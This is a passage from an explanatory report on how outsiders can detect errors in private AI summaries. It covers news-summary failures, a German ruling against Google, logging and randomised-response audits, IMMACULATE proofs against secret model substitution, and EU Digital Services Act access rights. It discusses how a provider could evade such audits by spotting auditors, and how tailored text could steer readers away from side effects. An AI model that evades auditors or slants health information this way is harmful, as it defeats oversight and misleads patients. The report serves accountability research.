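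When the publishers' lawyer complained by email on 2 February, Google replied that it could not process the complaint and referred the publishers to an online form. They submitted the form, but a search eight days later still produced similar text. On 28 May, the court ordered Google to stop repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google planned to appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

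The publishers succeeded despite the changing wording because they could show what Google had displayed on particular dates. They also had a reputation to protect and could afford a lawyer. Google argued that informed users know not to trust AI answers blindly and can check the links. The court answered that readers may take a self-contained statement at face value, which fits the earlier evidence that few people open the sources. Like Apple's withdrawal, the order prevents repetition but doesn't correct the accusation for people who had already read it.

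### What made the errors noticeable

In these cases, people found errors in private summaries as well as published ones, though publication didn't guarantee that errors would be found. Fans could catch the errors in Amazon's recap and show each other where they were, but errors in private or changing texts usually became public through someone with an unusual advantage. The BBC could check the summaries against its own headlines and the Post's journalists against their own articles, while the publishers knew their own business. *The Guardian* could publicise what it found and ask experts to explain the danger.

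Apple's false headlines were the easiest errors for ordinary people to recognise. News of a famous person's death or arrest would appear everywhere if it were true, so a phone owner could become suspicious without opening the article. The liver-test overviews were much harder to fault because their main problem was missing information.

Summaries of personal messages are easier to check, because the phone's owner can often open the original at once. heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* reports on an Apple summary that described a difficult hike as a suicide. An error like that is alarming enough to make someone read the message. A summary that left out the time of a meeting might cause more trouble, because the recipient would have no reason to open the message.

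### Errors that nobody reported

An error that nobody notices produces no case report, so these cases show how people can discover errors but not how often they miss them. Twenty reports about an assistant could mean that it made 40 errors and people reported half of them, or that it made 20,000 and people reported one in a thousand.

Counting publicly reported errors can make the more open publisher look worse. Bloomberg's three dozen corrections were public, while the Post's listeners had no public list of errors in their podcasts. Without the leaked tests, an outsider might have concluded that the podcasts were more reliable.

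People also tend to share errors that are shocking or funny. Indicator, for example, published a list of 35 notable AI failures from 2025. When Apple tested a new version of its news summaries that summer, heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* quoted one that began "Cannabis smells everywhere". Every part was true, but the parts made little sense together. A dull summary that left out an important qualification would be less likely to attract attention.

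Apple restored news summaries for everyone that September in iOS 26, with a label on each one. Before turning them on, users saw a red warning that summarisation "may change the meaning of the original headlines", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back*. A month later, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* mentioned finding no reports of controversial errors.

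His own experience is better evidence of improvement than the lack of reports. He used to see about one inaccurate summary a week across all his apps, and couldn't recall any since the feature's return. At the old rate, he would have expected about eight in two months. But this is one person's memory, and he may have missed errors that looked plausible. When AI Forensics later tested the model behind Apple's summaries on deliberately ambiguous texts, it found invented stereotypes that none of these press reports had mentioned.

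## Records and access that would let outsiders check

Outsiders can't count the errors in Apple's notification summaries, because the only copies are on people's phones. Most other AI summaries and explanations that only the recipient sees have the same problem. Providers could make them easier to check, and European law may soon require some providers to give outsiders access to part of their records.

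### A fixed core with a tailored layer

An assistant could begin every explanation of the invented trial with the same approved summary: "Within a year, 24 in 100 people on the drug relapsed, compared with 30 in 100 on placebo. Serious side effects affected 6 in 100 people on the drug and 2 in 100 on placebo." It would then add whatever suited the reader, label it as its own, and link each added claim to a passage in the trial paper.

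Each reader's private version would contain the same approved summary, so anyone could check it. A mistake in the summary would reach thousands of people, so somebody would be far more likely to report it than a mistake in a few tailored additions. The summary should therefore contain the points that would do the most damage if they were wrong or missing.

The evidence that a fixed, shared text would help people check AI rewrites is indirect. The news app TailorMadeTimes based its rewrites on a shared version of each article, and readers still spent much of their time reading that version, so people may well tolerate a fixed text. But the researchers didn't test whether it helped anyone notice errors.

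The tailored layer can also distort the message of the core. After the two approved sentences, an assistant might add, "What matters most for you is that the drug cut relapses by a fifth." The figure is correct and the link would lead to the right table, but the sentence draws the patient's attention away from the side effects. The marking would show her that nobody had approved the sentence, but she would have to open the link to find out more, and few people do that.

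Somebody also has to write the core. Investigators could do this for their own trials, but not for the letters and contracts that people paste into an assistant. People will disagree about what belongs in a core, though they could at least argue about a text that everyone can read.

### An inspectable generator

A provider could instead let outsiders test the assistant directly. It would publish the assistant's standing instructions, state which model version writes each answer, keep that version available for a fixed period, and give outsiders test accounts that behave like ordinary ones. An auditor could then submit the same trial paper from 50 test accounts and count the errors in the answers without reading anyone's conversations.

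Some faults are visible in the instructions. If they include "reassure anxious users about side effects", a pharmacist can object to that line in public, and changing it would affect every later explanation. Others show up only in testing. When Asgari and colleagues varied the instructions for writing clinical notes, the number of major errors changed greatly, in ways that would have been hard to predict by reading the instructions.

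Wang, Baumann and colleagues couldn't reproduce an app's results by copying unofficial versions of its instructions into API requests, so outsiders would need to test the app itself. Official instructions might work better. Stable versions also matter, because an audit of one model may not apply to its replacement.

Even a fully open generator can't always reproduce what a reader saw. Suppose a patient complains that the explanation she received left out the side effects, but she didn't keep a copy. An auditor who repeats the request may get a different text because the assistant has since saved new memories about the patient, or because a web search now finds different pages. The text may also differ because models usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random.

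Fixing the random numbers would not guarantee the same text either. As Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) explain in *IMMACULATE*, honest runs of one model on the same request can produce different outputs. The chips round their calculations, and the results vary from run to run. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. If "most" and "six" are that close, one run might continue "most people had no serious side effects" and another "six in 100 people had serious side effects". Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the two texts can diverge completely.

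Repeating the request many times is still useful. If 30 of 100 runs leave out the side effects, the patient's complaint is credible and the provider has a fault to fix. If none do, she may still be right, because an omission that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 runs. Settling what she read would require a saved copy of the text she was shown.

### Stored versions

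A provider could log each version together with its source, the reader profile, and the model version and settings that produced it. An auditor needs all of these in one record. She might mistake a faithful claim for an invented one if she couldn't see the source, and without the profile she couldn't tell whether a summary full of clinical terms had gone to a nurse or a patient.

Sampling from such a log would avoid the problems of recruiting volunteers, many of whom drop out. The sample would also include letters and test results that people themselves bring to assistants. But if the provider chose the sample, it could pick records without errors. To prevent this, the provider could publish a checksum of each day's log before the auditor picks entries at random, much as Certificate Transparency logs publish signed checksums. Each reader could also receive a receipt, which would let her prove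 it if the provider left her explanation out of the log.

The log would create a high privacy risk because it would hold people's medical letters next to the assistant's guesses about who they are. The easiest way to find errors that mostly affect a few readers is to read many versions written for the same person, but this is also the most intrusive way to sample. Removing names may not help much, because a rare disease and a home town can be enough to identify someone.

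A dispute over search data shows how hard it may be to agree on safeguards. Cybernews' *Google challenges EU search data order for AI rivals* reports that in July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, ordered Google to share search data with rival search engines and AI companies. The data include people's queries and how often they view answers. The Commission says anonymisation will protect users. Google has gone to court and objects to sharing search history "without sufficient anonymization" (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*).

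Google also has a commercial reason to object, since the data would help its competitors. Still, explanations would be harder to anonymise than search queries, because they may come with whole letters and reader profiles. An auditor would need thousands of records rather than millions, though, and could examine them where they are stored.

An outside researcher could read a sample of the logged explanations on the provider's own servers and leave with only her verdicts. The provider could delete the rest of the log after a month. These measures would limit the damage from a leak, but other researchers couldn't reread the explanations and dispute her verdicts. Asking readers for permission first would be fairer to them, though it could make the sample less representative.

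These methods don't work for summaries generated on a phone, because the provider has no log of them. Apple, for example, would have to collect users' messages to create one, which would remove a privacy protection those users have now. It might be better for each phone to check its own summaries and report only whether the checker flagged one.

Even that report might reveal something about the owner, but statisticians have a technique called randomised response that hides individual answers. The phone makes a virtual coin toss. On heads, it reports truthfully whether the checker flagged the summary. On tails, it tosses again and reports "flagged" or "clear" according to the second toss. Nobody can tell whether a particular report is true, but if p is the share of summaries that the checker really flagged, the share of reports that say "flagged" will be about

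r = p/2 + 1/4, so p = 2r − 1/2

If 25.5% of reports are marked "flagged", the true rate is about 1%. The random answers add a lot of noise, so the method needs many phones. With 10,000 reports, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.9 percentage points, nearly as large as the rate. With a million, it falls to about 0.09. The method could estimate an overall rate for a popular phone but would be poor at finding errors in a small group. The auditor would also have no text to read, so she couldn't tell whether the checker had been right or what it had missed.

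### Proving which model ran

Published details of a generator are of little use if the provider secretly uses something else, such as a smaller model to save money. Guo and colleagues designed IMMACULATE to detect such substitutions without making the provider reveal its model.

The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one model without revealing the model. For each answer, the provider records the scores behind every token choice and sends the user a commitment to those scores. The auditor sends requests that look like any other user's. She identifies herself and asks for proof only after receiving an answer, when the provider can no longer change how it answered.

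The provider then recomputes that answer with a high-precision copy of the promised model. The copy might produce a different word and diverge, so the provider makes it follow the original words and compares the two sets of scores at each step. If the promised model produced the answer, the scores should differ only by rounding errors. A cryptographic proof or protected hardware lets the auditor confirm that the provider did this calculation correctly.

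Guo and colleagues mainly measure the difference with the total variation distance between the two runs' probabilities for the next token. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If "most" and "six" have probabilities of 60% and 40% in one run, and 45% and 55% in the other, the distance is 0.15. The table gives the share of steps at which the distance was above 0.1.

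| What the provider ran | LLaMA3-70B promised | Qwen3-32B promised |
|---|---|---|
| The promised model | 0.017% | 0.17% |
| The promised model with cheaper, less precise arithmetic | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| A smaller model from the same family | 11% | 28% |

The test caught between 42% and 99% of individual answers from a smaller model, depending on the model and the type of question. It caught only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers written with less precise arithmetic. A low rate is enough if the auditor sends many requests. Suppose the provider cheats on one request in ten and the test catches 1% of the cheating. The chance that 3,000 random requests expose it at least once is

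1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.01)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Recording the scores slowed the models by 1% at most. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long to produce as the original answer, but a provider that handles billions of requests would need to produce only a few thousand proofs.

Guo and colleagues estimate that the test would flag fewer than one honest answer in 100,000, but they extrapolated this from a few thousand requests, none of which the test wrongly flagged. They produced the proofs inside a protected part of a processor, so an auditor using their prototype would have to trust the hardware.

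The method assumes that the provider cannot tell the auditor from an ordinary user. If the provider gave the cheaper model only to people with certain profiles, an auditor whose accounts never fitted those profiles would not detect the substitution.

IMMACULATE can't detect unfaithful versions because it only checks a run against the promised model, without comparing the answer with its source. If the promised model leaves the side effects out of every explanation, the proofs will still correctly confirm that this model wrote the explanations. But if outsiders had found that the same committed model left out harms in 2% of summaries, the proofs would give patients better reason to think that this result applied to the model they were using. The provider would also have to commit to the instructions and reader profile, since those affect the error rate too.

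### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

A provider can decline to do any of this, but the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, gives outsiders some rights that don't depend on a company's goodwill. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the resulting extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* puts the maximum fine at 6% of a company's annual worldwide turnover.

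It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Under the Act, a search engine must let users search "in principle, all websites", according to the definition quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. ChatGPT can search the web but often answers without doing so, and the Commission calls it a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging service. They also say that OpenAI arguably must assess the risks of the chat function as a "related system".

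If a patient asks ChatGPT what trials of a drug have found and it searches the web, the Act's extra duties probably apply to the summary, but they may not if she pastes in the trial paper and ChatGPT answers without searching. Even where the duties apply, most of the access rights were designed for other kinds of data.

| Right or duty | What it opens to outsiders | Does it reach a private explanation? |
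|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | The company's assessment of risks and its measures against them | Only indirectly |
| Vetted-researcher access, Article 40(4) | Data that the company does not publish | Possibly, if the company has kept it |
| Public-data access, Article 40(12) | Data that anyone can see in the service | Probably not, unless the reader has made it public |
| Advertisement repository, Article 39 | Adverts shown in the service | No |

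OpenAI will have to assess whether its service creates "systemic" risks, including risks to elections, fundamental rights and users' health. Independent auditors then check each year whether the assessment and the company's countermeasures are adequate. As Mondaq describes the task, auditors could complete it without comparing any explanation with its source, though they might well ask how OpenAI tests its health summaries.

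Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission will have powers to investigate the functionalities behind ChatGPT. This could let regulators go beyond the auditors' reports and inspect parts of the generator, but other outsiders might not get the same access.

### Access for vetted researchers

Article 40(4) of the DSA comes closest to giving outsiders access to a company's logs. It lets researchers request non-public data to study systemic risks, so a team could ask for evidence of how often ChatGPT's health explanations leave out serious harms. One patient's faulty explanation is unlikely to count as a systemic risk. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from Coimisiún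 na Meán, the Irish regulator. It handles most applications because most of the large companies have their EU base in Ireland.

The process is slow. *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson, describes an initial assessment, a full assessment, a formal request to the company, a chance for the company to seek changes, and possibly mediation. The regulator can later withdraw access if the researchers stop meeting the conditions.

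Applicants also have to work out what to ask for. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) includes notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Weller described the data catalogues that companies must provide as superficial so far, which leaves researchers to guess what a company might hold. Someone who wanted ChatGPT's explanations would need to know whether OpenAI keeps the reader profile behind each one, because a right of access can't recover a profile that wasn't kept.

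No application under Article 40(4) had succeeded by the time of Weller's talk on 16 September 2026, more than ten months after the process opened. One of the first applications, which AlgorithmWatch announced on 30 October 2025, concerned Google's AI Overviews. AlgorithmWatch asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the overview, according to its article *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*

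Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote on 4 September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch was "already using" vetted access for this investigation. But AlgorithmWatch's own account describes only a request to the German regulator, and Weller's statement came 12 days after their article. AlgorithmWatch had probably not received any data by then.

AlgorithmWatch's request to Google would reveal little about faithfulness even if it succeeded. The group had seen overviews that named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after he had left office, but it asked for traffic figures, not a sample of overviews and their sources. The figures would help show how many readers rely on an overview alone. The Commission said Google submitted a risk assessment before launching AI Overviews in the EU, according to MLex's *Google’s AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU’s DSA*. AlgorithmWatch complains that outsiders still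 don't know how Google assessed the risks.

### Public data and adverts

Article 40(12) is open to more people, including researchers at non-profit organisations, and doesn't require a regulator's approval. Verfassungsblog's *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (2025) describes it as covering what a company displays in its public interface. A patient's private chat isn't public in this sense, although a conversation she posts as a public link might be.

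It is less clear whether ChatGPT's answers to a researcher's own questions count as public data. Anyone can ask it about a clinical trial, but it writes each answer for one account, and companies already dispute which data is public. If these answers did count, researchers who use simulated users could argue that OpenAI must let them collect answers automatically, but they still wouldn't see what real patients had received.

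Researchers can enforce this right but may have to wait years, as they did with X, formerly Twitter. Article 40(12) took effect in 2023. X approved only 4.7% of the requests it received, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International access to public data for research on the Hungarian elections. The ruling confirmed that researchers can sue in their own countries.

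X has since promised free access and faster decisions, and will state in its terms that eligible researchers may collect public data automatically. The Commission accepted these remedies on 15 July 2026. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, notes that researchers will have to submit new applications to find out whether X has changed. This effort concerned public posts, which are far less sensitive than conversations about health.

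Adverts already have a public record, which private explanations lack. Article 39 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms and search engines to keep a searchable collection of the adverts they show. Each advert must stay there until a year after it was last shown, and the collection must not contain personal data about the people who saw the adverts, according to *Art. 39 DSA*, a copy of the text from the law firm Hannes Snellman. A financial adviser can therefore look for a fraudulent advert aimed at people in debt, even if the adviser would never be shown it. The collections can also help researchers study which groups a company targets, according to ÖIAT's *Stress Testing Advertising Repositories* (2026).

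OpenAI plans to show adverts in ChatGPT across Europe, so Vermeulen and Lemoine expect that it will have to publish such a collection. If a clinic's advert appears beside a patient's explanation of the trial, outsiders will be able to look up the advert but not the explanation.

OpenAI couldn't safely publish the explanations in the same way, because an explanation may respond to a patient's own diagnosis, while an advert shown to many people usually needn't include anything personal. A public collection could still hold approved core texts and the general instructions for tailoring them, since neither needs to contain anything about a particular reader.
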